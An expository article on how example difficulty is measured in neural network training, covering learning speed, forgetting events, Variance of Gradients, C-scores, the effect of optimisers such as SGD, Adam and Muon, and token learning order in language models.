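# Learning speed, Variance of Gradients and Jacobian norms as measures of example difficulty

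## What example difficulty means and what a training run records

An example difficulty score is a number that ranks one item of a dataset, such as a labeled photograph, from easy to hard for a machine-learning model. A neural network that learns to classify photographs gets some right almost from the start of training and others only near the end, and many of the same photographs are hard again when someone retrains the network from scratch. Researchers have proposed many such scores. Learning speed measures how early, and how lastingly, the network classifies a training example correctly. Variance of Gradients (VoG) measures how much the network's sensitivity to each pixel changes during training. The Jacobian norm measures how strongly all the network's outputs react, at one moment in training, to small changes in the image.

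Difficulty scores help people choose which examples to inspect or discard. Someone auditing a dataset of a million images can look at just the few hundred hardest, which is the use that *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020) proposes for VoG. A search for label errors also starts with the hardest images, because a cat labeled "dog" has little in common with the dogs. Discarding the easiest images can reduce the computation needed for training. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) removed half of a standard training set using a score of this kind, and test accuracy rose slightly.

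### One training run

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, bird, cat, ship and so on), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A typical classifier for it is ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-20 on this dataset 40 times to measure how much difficulty scores vary. Any one of those runs can serve as an example.

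An image enters the network as 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels) and ten numbers come out, one per class. These raw class scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network given a photograph of a bird outputs a logit of 4 for "bird", 2 for "airplane" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The softmax probabilities are then 0.78 for bird, 0.11 for airplane and about 0.014 for each of the rest. The network predicts "bird", and its confidence is 0.78.

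Training uses a single number to measure how bad an answer is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax probability of the labelled class. For the bird, the loss is −ln 0.78, or 0.25. If someone had mislabelled the photograph "airplane", the same output would have a loss of 2.25.

Training takes a small random batch of images (a minibatch), computes how the loss on them would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one pass through all the training images. With minibatches of 100, an epoch on CIFAR-10 is 500 updates. Kwok and colleagues trained for 160 epochs, or 80,000 updates. The usual advice, as in the tutorial *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), is to reshuffle the images before each epoch.

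The starting weights and the shuffling are random, and "seed" refers to these random choices. Two runs with different seeds end in different networks even when the data, the architecture and all the settings are the same. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment of training. The final weights don't record the order in which the network learned its images, so anything that depends on that order has to come from checkpoints or a log kept during training.

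### Two gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes that show how one quantity changes as each of many others changes. Papers on example difficulty use the word for two different lists, which are easy to confuse.

The parameter gradient has one entry per weight, showing how the loss on an example changes as that weight changes. Training uses it to update the weights. Paul and colleagues' difficulty score, GraNd, is the length of an example's parameter gradient at a given point in training, averaged over several runs. An example with a large GraNd score would, by itself, change the weights a lot. Paul and colleagues also derived an approximation that takes less computation, the length of the error vector. The error vector is the softmax probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and by the chain rule the label enters the parameter gradient only through it.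 If the remaining factors are of similar size for all examples and roughly at right angles across classes, the length of the error vector ranks examples almost as well as GraNd. For the bird above, that length is 0.25 with the correct label and 1.19 with the label "airplane".

The input gradient shows how one output of the network changes as each pixel changes, while the weights stay fixed. It has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels on which a classification most depends. Close to a given image $I_0$, they treated the score $S_c$ of class $c$ as a linear function of the image:

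$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A small change to a pixel with a large entry in $w$ would change the class score $S_c$ a lot. $S_c$ is the logit because the gradient of the softmax probability mixes evidence for the class with evidence against every other class. For example, the probability of "bird" can rise merely because the logit for "airplane" falls. The same issue arises with every score built on input gradients.

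VoG is the variance of the input gradient, which is the derivative of a logit with respect to the pixels. This gradient does not involve the loss, and the label only determines which logit to differentiate. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless motivate VoG in terms of the parameter gradient. They write that hard examples show more variance in "gradient updates" than easy ones, because the loss on easy examples does not keep dominating training. The motivation may still be right, since weights that keep changing because of one image could also keep changing the network's response to its pixels. But this connection between the two gradients is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

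### What each score takes from the run

| Score | What it needs for each image | When | Numbers per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | right or wrong, or the softmax probability of the labelled class | throughout training | 160, at one per epoch |
| VoG | input gradient of one logit | several checkpoints | 3,072 per checkpoint |
| Jacobian norm | input gradients of all ten outputs | one checkpoint | 30,720 |

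With ten checkpoints, VoG starts from 30,720 numbers, as many as the Jacobian norm. VoG follows one class through ten checkpoints, while the Jacobian norm covers ten classes at one point in training, so the two measures won't necessarily agree.

Learning speed takes by far the least extra computation. The network computes its answer for every image in the minibatch anyway, so the experimenter only has to record it, though images from the same epoch then meet slightly different weights. The alternative is to pause training at fixed intervals and run all the images through the same weights. Input gradients need an extra backward pass for each image and each logit. The two scores of Paul and colleagues differ in a similar way. In the comparison in *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025), the error-vector score is computed directly from logged predictions, while GraNd takes an additional sweep over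 the data, with a forward and a backward pass per example.

Some researchers combine several scores instead of choosing one. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of why image networks fail in scientific domains, computes learning speed, VoG and several other scores, using ten checkpoints for those that follow training. It rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, because a single score may not distinguish hard examples from members of a particular subgroup of the data. This is a reasonable precaution, but averaging such different quantities hides which of them made an image look hard.

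### Three senses of "difficult"

An image can be difficult in the sense that a network learns it late in training, or in the sense that networks trained without it get it wrong. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, call these the learning view and the statistical view. The consistency score, which is the average accuracy on the image across networks trained without it, belongs to the statistical view. An image can also be difficult for people, which researchers measure by how much annotators disagree about it or how long people need to see it to recognise it (the minimum viewing time).

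These senses of difficulty often agree, but not always. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a different random 90% of the images, so that every image was sometimes in the training set and sometimes held out. In both cases they recorded the image's prediction depth, which is how many layers it passes through before the network's answer settles. On average, images with a greater prediction depth are also learned later. Small garden birds had a low depth both in training and when held out. Ostriches had a low depth in training, where the label helps the network connect them to other birds. They had a high depth when held out, because the picture is ambiguous without the label, and networks were likely to misclassify them. Birds in flight against a blue background had a low depth when held out, because networks settled early on "airplane", and a high depth in training,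 because networks had trouble connecting them to the other birds.

Difficulty for people can also differ from difficulty for a network. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) derived human difficulty from CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. People easily recognised one airplane photographed directly from the side, but the network classified it as a ship. Other images were hard for people, but the network classified them correctly and with too much confidence because the training set contained very similar images.

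Learning speed measures the first of these senses by construction. VoG and the Jacobian norm instead measure how sensitive the network's output is to the pixels. Whether that sensitivity tracks difficulty in any of the three senses is an empirical question.

### Difficult for which network, and among which images?

According to Kwok and colleagues, the difficulty of an example cannot be defined independently of the rest of the training data, the model and the training algorithm.

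Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) report the clearest experiments on the role of the other images in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. They trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-20, on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran the training with eight seeds, stopped each run when the network had half of the training images right, and counted how often each image was still wrong. If chance alone determined which images were wrong, about 5,000 would have been wrong all eight times and about 5,000 right all eight times. The actual counts were 248,551 and 252,186, so the ranking is largely the same across seeds.

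Their explanation starts from the parameter gradient. If $g(x)$ is the parameter gradient of image $x$ and $\eta$ is the step size, one update on a minibatch changes the loss on $x$ by approximately

$$-\eta \sum_{x'} g(x) \cdot g(x')$$

where the sum runs over the images $x'$ in the minibatch. The loss on $x$ therefore falls quickly when the gradients of many other images point the same way as its own. On this theory an easy image is one that has a lot in common with the rest of the training set.

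One experiment tested whether an image's difficulty depends on the training set, using one set of 500,000 easier images and another of 500,000 harder ones. A network trained on the easier images classified 71% of held-out easy images correctly, while a network trained on the harder images classified 17% of the same kind of image correctly. The easy images were therefore difficult for the network trained on the harder set.

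Chatterjee and Zielinski then trained a second network, AlexNet, on one image at a time and counted the steps until the loss fell below 0.05. Across 500 images of each kind, the always-wrong images took an average of 40.76 steps and the always-right ones 43.12, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that hardness is not an intrinsic property of examples and emerges only through interaction with other examples. That seems too strong. A network with a single training image can fit it by raising the logit of the labelled class whatever the pixels are, so the test shows that no image is especially hard to memorise alone. It has little bearing on whether a blurred photograph, say, would be hard to tell from other classes in almost any realistic training set.

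Difficulty also depends on the model, though networks of the same family tend to agree on it. AlexNet also learned the images that ResNet-50 always got wrong later than those ResNet-50 always got right. Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, found that different convolutional networks largely share their easy and hard examples, and that the easy ones look alike while the hard ones are diverse. Agreement is weaker between less similar networks. The prediction depths that Baldock and colleagues measured matched better between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a plain network without filters. Starting weights can matter too. Chatterjee and Zielinski point to earlier work in which specially constructed starting weights made previously easy examples much harder to learn, with the same architecture and data.

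No single visible property seems to mark the hard images in every dataset. *Diversity Without Labels* (2026) compares a label-free image feature, meant for choosing training subsets, with several difficulty scores. On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, the 10% of images with the highest feature values were 0.63 standard deviations harder than average. On PascalVOC, the hard images had low values, and on CIFAR-10 the feature had little relation to difficulty.

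### Comparing two rankings

Difficulty scores come in different units, so researchers usually compare the orderings they produce. Rank correlation does this. Take five images and two scores, with invented numbers:

| Image | Epoch learned | Rank | VoG | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 4 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
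| E | 80 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |

With $n$ images, no ties, and a difference $d$ between the two ranks of each image, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Only the order of the values matters, so the result would be the same if image E had taken 800 epochs. This makes rank correlation suitable for difficulty scores, which Kwok and colleagues note tend to rise and fall together without following a straight line.

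Some difficulty scores are high for hard images and others are high for easy ones. Average accuracy over training, a common version of learning speed, is high for easy images, while VoG is high for hard ones, so the two correlate negatively when they agree on which images are hard. Kwok and colleagues multiply scores that are high for easy images by −1 before comparing.

Two scores can also correlate highly and still disagree about which example is hardest. In the table the correlation is 0.8, but the hardest image is E by one score and D by the other, so an auditor with time to check only one image would open a different one depending on the score. Conversely, a single image can make the correlation low. If A to D keep the same order under both scores, but E is the hardest by learning speed and the easiest by VoG, the correlation drops to exactly 0.

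## Learning speed and the consistency score

Researchers have defined learning speed in several ways, and the definitions can rank the same images differently. Most definitions start from a record of whether the network classified each image correctly at each epoch.

### Five definitions

The table shows such a record for three images over six epochs, with invented results. A 1 means that the network was right.

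| Image | Epochs 1 to 6 | First correct epoch | Correct from this epoch on | Cumulative accuracy | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0 |
| B | 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 5 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2 |
| C | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 5 | 5 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0 |

B is the easiest image and C the hardest when ranked by first correct epoch. Luck can distort this measure, because a network with random weights gets about one in ten CIFAR-10 images right, so some images will look easy before the network has learned anything.

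Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, define an image's "learned iteration" as the earliest epoch from which the network classifies it correctly through the end of training. By this measure, A comes first, and B and C tie. The measure depends heavily on the end of training. If the network had also misclassified A at epoch 6, A would have no learned iteration, even though the network would still have classified it correctly in four of the six epochs.

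Cumulative accuracy is the share of epochs in which the network classified the image correctly. It ranks the images A, B, C, and one lucky or unlucky epoch changes it only a little. But it produces ties, because a run of 200 epochs allows only 201 different values for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

Cumulative confidence avoids most ties by averaging the softmax probability of the labelled class, $p_t(y \mid x)$, over the $T$ epochs so far:

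$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y \mid x)$$

An image that the network gets right with probability 0.4 now scores lower than one it gets right with probability 0.99.

The fifth measure counts forgetting events, which *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines as changes from a correct to an incorrect classification. B has two, between epochs 1 and 2 and between epochs 3 and 4. A and C have none, so by this count C is as easy as A, although the network took until epoch 5 to learn C. B is the hardest of the three by this count, although it is the easiest by first correct epoch.

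### Forgetting events in practice

Networks trained on one task and then another often forget the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Toneva and colleagues asked whether something similar happens within a single dataset, since each minibatch is in effect a small task. Checking every image after every update would take too much computation, so they compared the network's prediction each time an image came up in a minibatch with its prediction the previous time. Their count of how often an image is forgotten is a lower bound, because the network could forget and relearn it several times between appearances. With minibatches of 100, about 500 updates separate two appearances of the same CIFAR-10 image.

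The network can't forget an image it never classifies correctly, so a plain count of forgetting events would place that image among the easiest. Toneva and colleagues therefore sort such images as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

They call an image unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never misclassifies it afterwards. On CIFAR-10, 15,628 training images (31.3%) were unforgettable in all five of their runs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% were unforgettable, but this fell to 75.3% when they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. The shuffled images contain the same information, but they suit a convolutional network less well because it relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels, and the shuffling breaks up the strokes.

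Chance seems to explain little of this. In a control experiment, Toneva and colleagues replaced the real updates with random ones of similar size, and the network forgot no image more than twice.

Forgetting counts can't rank the easiest images, since almost a third of CIFAR-10 has a count of zero, but they are more informative about the hard ones. The most forgotten images tended to be unusual, such as a truck against a brown background, while the unforgettable ones showed things like a plane in a clear sky. The network also tended to get the often-forgotten images badly wrong. At each forgetting event, Toneva and colleagues subtracted the highest logit of another class from the correct logit. The rank correlation between this margin, which is negative, and the number of forgetting events was −0.74.

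Images like B, which the network learns early and then forgets, are common. The rank correlation between when the network first learned an image and its number of forgetting events was only 0.56. The network classified many of the forgettable images correctly within their first three or four appearances. A first correct classification is therefore weak evidence that the network has really learned the image.

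Forgetting counts are also useful for shrinking a dataset. Toneva and colleagues removed the least forgotten images first and retrained from scratch. Removing 30% of CIFAR-10 this way left test accuracy about the same, while removing images at random reduced it quickly.

### The consistency score

Each of these measures describes images that the network trains on. A large network can fit almost any label, including a wrong one, so a correct answer on a training image may reflect memorisation. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore asked how often networks classify an image correctly when they have not trained on it, and how much other training data they need to do so.

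They illustrate this with a network that has to tell chairs from other objects. An ordinary chair resembles many other chairs, so a network that has seen a few of them will recognise it. A rocking chair resembles fewer, and an iron throne resembles almost none, so a network may get the throne wrong even after seeing most of the dataset.

The consistency profile turns this into a curve. For an image $x$ with label $y$, and a training set $D$ of $n$ examples drawn at random from the data distribution $\mathcal{P}$, it is

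$$C_{\mathcal{P},n}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \mathcal{P}^n}\left[\,\mathbb{P}\big(f(x;\, D \setminus \{(x,y)\}) = y\big)\right]$$

Here $f(x; D \setminus \{(x,y)\})$ is the label a network predicts for $x$ after training on $D$ with that image removed. The formula gives the share of such networks that answer correctly, averaged over many random training sets. As $n$ grows, the profile rises early for the ordinary chair and late, or never, for the iron throne.

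The consistency score, or C-score, is the average of the profile over the training-set sizes:

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_n\left[C_{\mathcal{P},n}(x,y)\right]$$

A high C-score means an easy image. Suppose the training sets contain 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the dataset. An image that every network gets right at every size has a C-score of 1. An image that every network gets wrong up to 50% and right from 60% onwards has a C-score of 4/9, or 0.44. Networks trained on 90% of the data get both images right, so only the results at 50% and below distinguish them.

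Averaging over training set sizes matters because no single size separates all the images well. Many images score near the bottom of the scale when there is little data and near the top when there is a lot. The size that agreed best with the full average was 10% of the data for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10, and 40% or 50% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder. Harder datasets seem to need more examples to reveal the differences between images.

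C-scores are easily confused with cumulative accuracy, the proportion of training iterations in which the network classifies an example correctly. *A Study on the Predictability of Sample Learning Consistency* (Raymond-Sáez, Hurtado and Soto, 2022) describes the C-score as this proportion, but the C-score depends only on the final answers of networks that never trained on the image.

### Estimating it with 18,000 networks

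Computing the C-score directly from its definition is infeasible. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and as many possible training-set sizes, and a decent average needs perhaps 1,000 networks for each combination of image and size, or more than two trillion networks in total.

Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of networks they had to train in two ways. Accuracy on an image changes smoothly with the size of the training set, so they used only nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. They also tested each network on many images at once. A network trained on a random 70% of CIFAR-10 can be tested on all 15,000 images left out of its training set. With 2,000 such networks, each image is left out about 600 times. At 90% of the data, this falls to about 200 times, which is still enough for a fair estimate. They trained 2,000 networks for each of the nine sizes, or 18,000 in total.

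The procedure needs only two tables, each with a row per network and a column per image. One records which images each network trained on, and the other records which it got wrong. An image's score at a given training-set size is the fraction of networks not trained on it that classified it correctly.

Jiang and colleagues trained more networks than necessary. They split the 2,000 networks for each subset size into two halves and computed C-scores from each half, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.9996. About 64 networks per size, or 576 in total, gave a good approximation. ImageNet is so large that even this would have taken a lot of computation, so there they used a single size and trained 2,000 ResNet-50 networks, each on 70% of the images.

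Jiang and colleagues found that the lowest-ranked images included ones with apparently wrong labels, ambiguous images and unusual specimens, such as a burning forest or a bottle lying on its side. On some of these, the networks did worse than random guessing even when trained on 90% of the data. More data does not always help, because it can strengthen the general pattern that leads to the wrong answer. They compare this to children who learn that English verbs take "-ed" in the past tense and start saying "goed".

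### Predicting the C-score from one training run

Even 576 networks are too many for most purposes, so Jiang and colleagues looked for a cheaper stand-in. An image with many similar neighbours of its own class ought to have a high C-score, and the simplest way to look for neighbours is to compare pixels. One of their measures adds up the similarity of $x$ to every other image $x_i$, with a plus sign for images of the same class and a minus sign for the rest:

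$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pm K(x_i, x), \qquad K(x_i,x) = e^{-\|x_i - x\|^2/h^2}$$

The constant $h$ sets how close two images have to be to count as neighbours. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the C-score on CIFAR-10. The best of the four pixel-based measures reached 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on CIFAR-100. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows, because an airplane and a ship against the same blue background can be closer to each other than two photographs of airplanes. Distances between the images' representations inside a trained network agreed better with the C-score, but computing them requires training a network first.

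Anyone training a network can record learning speed during training. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and computed cumulative confidence after each epoch. Its rank correlation with the C-score peaked at about 0.9. Two other averages over training did slightly worse: the network's highest softmax probability for any class and the entropy of its probabilities (how evenly they spread over the classes). Forgetting events also did slightly worse and took more epochs to reach their peak correlation, probably because the network can only forget an image after learning it. A count of forgetting events therefore gives no information about the hardest images early in training.

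The correlation of 0.9 is close to the best one could expect. The published CIFAR-10 scores come from small Inception networks, another convolutional design. When Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with estimates from ResNet-18 and two other architectures, the rank correlations were just above 0.91. A single run therefore correlates with the C-score about as well as C-scores from different architectures correlate with one another. However, 0.9 is the value at the best epoch, which one can't identify in advance without C-scores, and the result is for CIFAR-10, a small and fairly clean dataset.

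### Why the two measures agree

A close match between learning speed and the C-score is not guaranteed, even though both concern easy and hard images. Learning speed describes training images during training, while the C-score describes images that the network never trained on. A network that stored every training image separately, as in a lookup table, would get all its training images right after one epoch and do no better than chance on new ones. Learning speed would then carry no information about the C-score.

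Jiang and colleagues explain the match much as Chatterjee and Zielinski explain easy images: examples that share a pattern have aligned parameter gradients, so they help one another. Separating out the image's own term in Chatterjee and Zielinski's sum shows how this connects the two measures. Over one epoch, the loss on a training image $x$ changes by roughly

$$-\eta\,\|g(x)\|^2 \;-\; \eta \sum_{x' \neq x} g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

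The first term is the effect of training on $x$ itself, and the sum is the effect of training on all the other images. For an image outside the training set, only the sum remains. If the first term were much larger than the sum, the network would learn each image by memorising it, and learning speed would have little to do with whether networks trained without the image classify it correctly. If the sum is much larger, the images that the network learns early are the ones it would also get right without training on them. The correlation of 0.9 suggests that the sum largely determines the order in which the network learns images.

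This is indirect evidence, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare the gradients, which have millions of entries per image. They did test one consequence of the explanation. CIFAR-10 has many images with high C-scores and few with low ones, so each regular image has many others that help the model learn it. Jiang and colleagues grouped the images by C-score, kept about 400 from each group, and trained on this smaller, balanced set. The group with the lowest scores passed 30% accuracy near epoch 50, whereas it had been below 20% at that point on the full dataset. The groups with the highest scores learned more slowly than before. Both changes fit the explanation, since the balanced set has fewer regular images to reinforce one another and compete with the irregular ones. A smaller dataset also means fewer updates per epoch, which by itself should have slowed every group. The highest and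 lowest groups still stayed clearly apart on the balanced set. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because regular images resemble one another, while irregular images differ in many ways, so learning one still doesn't help with the others.

Toneva and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable images and 5,000 forgettable ones, switching every 20 epochs. Training on the forgettable images reduced the network's accuracy on the unforgettable ones very little, but training on the unforgettable images sharply reduced its accuracy on the forgettable ones. One would expect this if the patterns in the unforgettable images also occur in the forgettable ones, while the peculiarities of a forgettable image occur almost nowhere else.

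If difficulty depends on the other images in the dataset, it should be hard to predict from one image alone. Raymond-Sáez and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 80% of CIFAR-100 to estimate C-scores from images. On the remaining images, their best method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true C-scores, and on CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.23. They conclude that an image's own features are not the main factor in its difficulty. The experiment is limited evidence for this because the networks saw each image without its label, and the C-score depends on both. With only 40,000 training images, a network might also fail to learn features that predict the C-score.

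### Optimiser and training regime

If an image's learning speed depends on how updates for other images affect it, the update rule should matter too. Jiang and colleagues compared two rules on CIFAR-10. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the minibatch gradient. Adam also adjusts the step for each weight, so that weights with small gradients still move a reasonable distance.

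With both SGD and Adam, the network learned images with high C-scores first. Under SGD, learning speed differed widely between the C-score groups, and accuracy on the lowest-scoring images hardly improved while the step size was large. Under Adam, the groups differed less and training converged sooner. Test accuracy was 95.14% with SGD and 92.97% with Adam. Jiang and colleagues suggest that SGD imposes a kind of curriculum, in which the network learns the strongest patterns before the exceptions.

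The suggestion is reasonable, but comparing two training recipes can't establish it. The optimisers differ in many ways besides the order in which images become correctly classified, and any of these differences could affect test accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against epochs, so part of the narrower spread under Adam may reflect faster overall progress.

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, avoided the problem of pace by comparing networks at moments when their average training loss was the same. They wanted to know what happens to the order when a network can't develop new internal features. In what theorists call the lazy regime, the weights move so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model, one whose output is a fixed set of features multiplied by adjustable weights. George and colleagues produced this regime by changing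 the network's output from $f_\theta(x)$ to

$$f_{\theta_0}(x) + \alpha\,\big(f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the starting weights, and by dividing the step size by $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary training. With $\alpha = 100$ a tiny movement of the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit the data while its weights stay almost where they started.

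They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in both the lazy and the ordinary regime and followed the loss on ten groups of images, ranked by C-score. Both regimes learned images with high C-scores first, but the lead of these images was larger in ordinary training. In a second experiment, they gave 15% of the training images a random wrong label. Both networks at first learned only the correctly labelled images. The lazy network started to memorise the wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images had fallen to about 1.5, and the ordinary network only when it had fallen to about 1.25. Ordinary training thus fits the easy images for longer before it starts to fit the difficult ones.

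To check whether the step size could explain the difference, George and colleagues also repeated ordinary training with four step sizes between 0.01 and 0.000001. At equal progress, accuracy on the wrongly labelled images was the same for all four step sizes, at least in the first part of training. This weakens the idea that a large step size makes SGD learn hard images later.

Favouring easy images is not always good, because an image can be easy when it fits a misleading pattern. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network learning to recognise blond hair can make quick progress by recognising women. In ordinary training, the network learned the images that fit this shortcut faster than in the lazy regime, at the expense of the others. Early in training, the lazy network did better on a test set with equal numbers of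 each group.

In a small model by George and colleagues, the training regime can even reverse the order in which examples are learned. The prediction is linear in the input, but each coefficient is half the square of a weight, so a coefficient grows faster once it has already grown. Two training examples lie in separate input directions. The first has an input of length 2 and a target of 0.5, and the second has an input of length 1 and a target of 4. In the lazy regime, the speed at which the model learns each example is proportional to the square of its input length, whatever its target. The ratio is 4 to 1, so the model learns the first example sooner. In ordinary training from small starting weights, the speed is proportional to the input length times the target. The ratio is then 1 to 4, so the model learns the second example sooner. The data and the final solution are the same in both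 regimes.

### Muon

Most of the experiments on learning order used SGD or Adam. Since then, many developers have adopted Muon, an optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A gradient matrix breaks down into directions of different strengths. Muon gives them all the same strength, so a rare pattern with a weak gradient gets as large a step as a common one.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked out the consequences for a linear classifier and data with unequal class sizes. Let $p_c$ be the share of class $c$, $\mu$ the length of its average input, $\sigma^2$ the noise and $\eta$ the step size. Under gradient descent, the part of the weights that recognises class $c$ grows as

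$$w_c(t) \approx \frac{\mu p_c}{r_c}\left(1 - e^{-\eta r_c t}\right), \qquad r_c = \mu^2 p_c + \sigma^2$$

Under a simplified version of Muon, $w_c$ increases by $\eta$ at every step until it reaches the same final value, $\mu p_c / r_c$. One example in the paper has three classes with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, $\mu = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.125$ and $\eta = 0.01$. By these formulas, gradient descent needs about 370, 540 and 710 steps to bring the three classes to 90% of their final values, and the simplified Muon needs 72, 64 and 55. Gradient descent learns the most common class first, while the simplified Muon finishes learning the rarest class first because that class has the smallest final value.

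Real networks show a milder version of this. Vasudeva and colleagues trained ResNets on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 20 times as many images as others. Accuracy on the common classes was similar for all optimisers, but Muon was more accurate on the rare classes, especially early in training. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports a similar gain over AdamW, a variant of Adam, on the rare groups of an unbalanced version of MNIST.

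The more even pace has drawbacks, according to Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They added a bright pixel to every MNIST digit, and its position revealed the label, so a network could use either the digit's shape or the pixel. The SGD network relied on the shape alone for much longer, while the Muon network came to depend more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better, because the pixel was now the strongest pattern and SGD learned it first. In another small task, the network had to connect several input formats with several output formats after seeing only some of the combinations in training. The SGD network found the common rule and handled the unseen combinations, while the network trained with simplified Muon memorised the training combinations one by one.

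These experiments follow classes and features, not individual images, so they do not show how Muon would change a ranking of single images. The choice of optimiser seems likely to matter. If the optimiser stops favouring common patterns, how early a network learns an image will depend less on how much that image has in common with others. The correlation of 0.9 between learning speed and the C-score came from a network trained with SGD, so it may be different with Muon.

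### Learning order in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Each position is therefore a separate example, and researchers can track the model's loss on it during training.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models with 124 million weights each and tracked their predictions for a million tokens at 222 checkpoints. They measured surprisal, the cross-entropy loss with a base-2 logarithm. A token's "age of acquisition" is the point, on a logarithmic scale of training steps, at which its smoothed surprisal has fallen halfway from random guessing to its minimum. Forgetting is the sum of all later rises in the curve. Both definitions adapt the measures used for images to a task with 50,000 possible answers, where the model is rarely simply right or wrong.

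The models learned frequent tokens earlier and forgot them less. Their predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, at around step 1,000, and then the statistics of pairs, triples and longer sequences in turn. The correlation between age of acquisition and forgetting was 0.14, compared with the 0.56 that Toneva and colleagues found for images. How early a model learns an example therefore seems less related to how often it forgets it in text than in images, although the two studies used different measures of forgetting.

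All these tokens came from text that the models had not trained on, so their age of acquisition measures how soon a model can generalise to them. For images, learning speed is measured on training examples, and a separate experiment was needed to link it to performance on unseen examples. In this respect, age of acquisition on unseen text lies between learning speed and the C-score.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, extended the method to models of up to 6 billion weights. They found that the loss on a single token usually stays level, drops within a fairly short interval, and stays level again. They fitted each token's loss $\ell_i$ at training step $a$ with an S-shaped curve:

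$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma\big(\lambda_i(a - \tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss ends at $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ after a total drop of $\Delta_i$. The parameter $\lambda_i$ sets how sudden the drop is, and $\tau_i$, the middle of the drop, is the token's learning time. On average, the model learned tokens from books, scientific papers and general web pages first, then mathematics, then reasoning and code. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that required a long stretch of preceding text.

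Wang and colleagues also tested whether the learning order stays similar when the training data changes, using synthetic arithmetic problems of ten lengths. One model saw all lengths equally often, and another saw mostly short problems. The correlation between the two learning orders was 0.87, with worse agreement on problems that the models learned late. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that different models also learn whole tasks in a similar order. It counts a task as learned at the first step where performance exceeds a threshold, even if the model later loses the skill, just as the first correct epoch for images ignores later forgetting.

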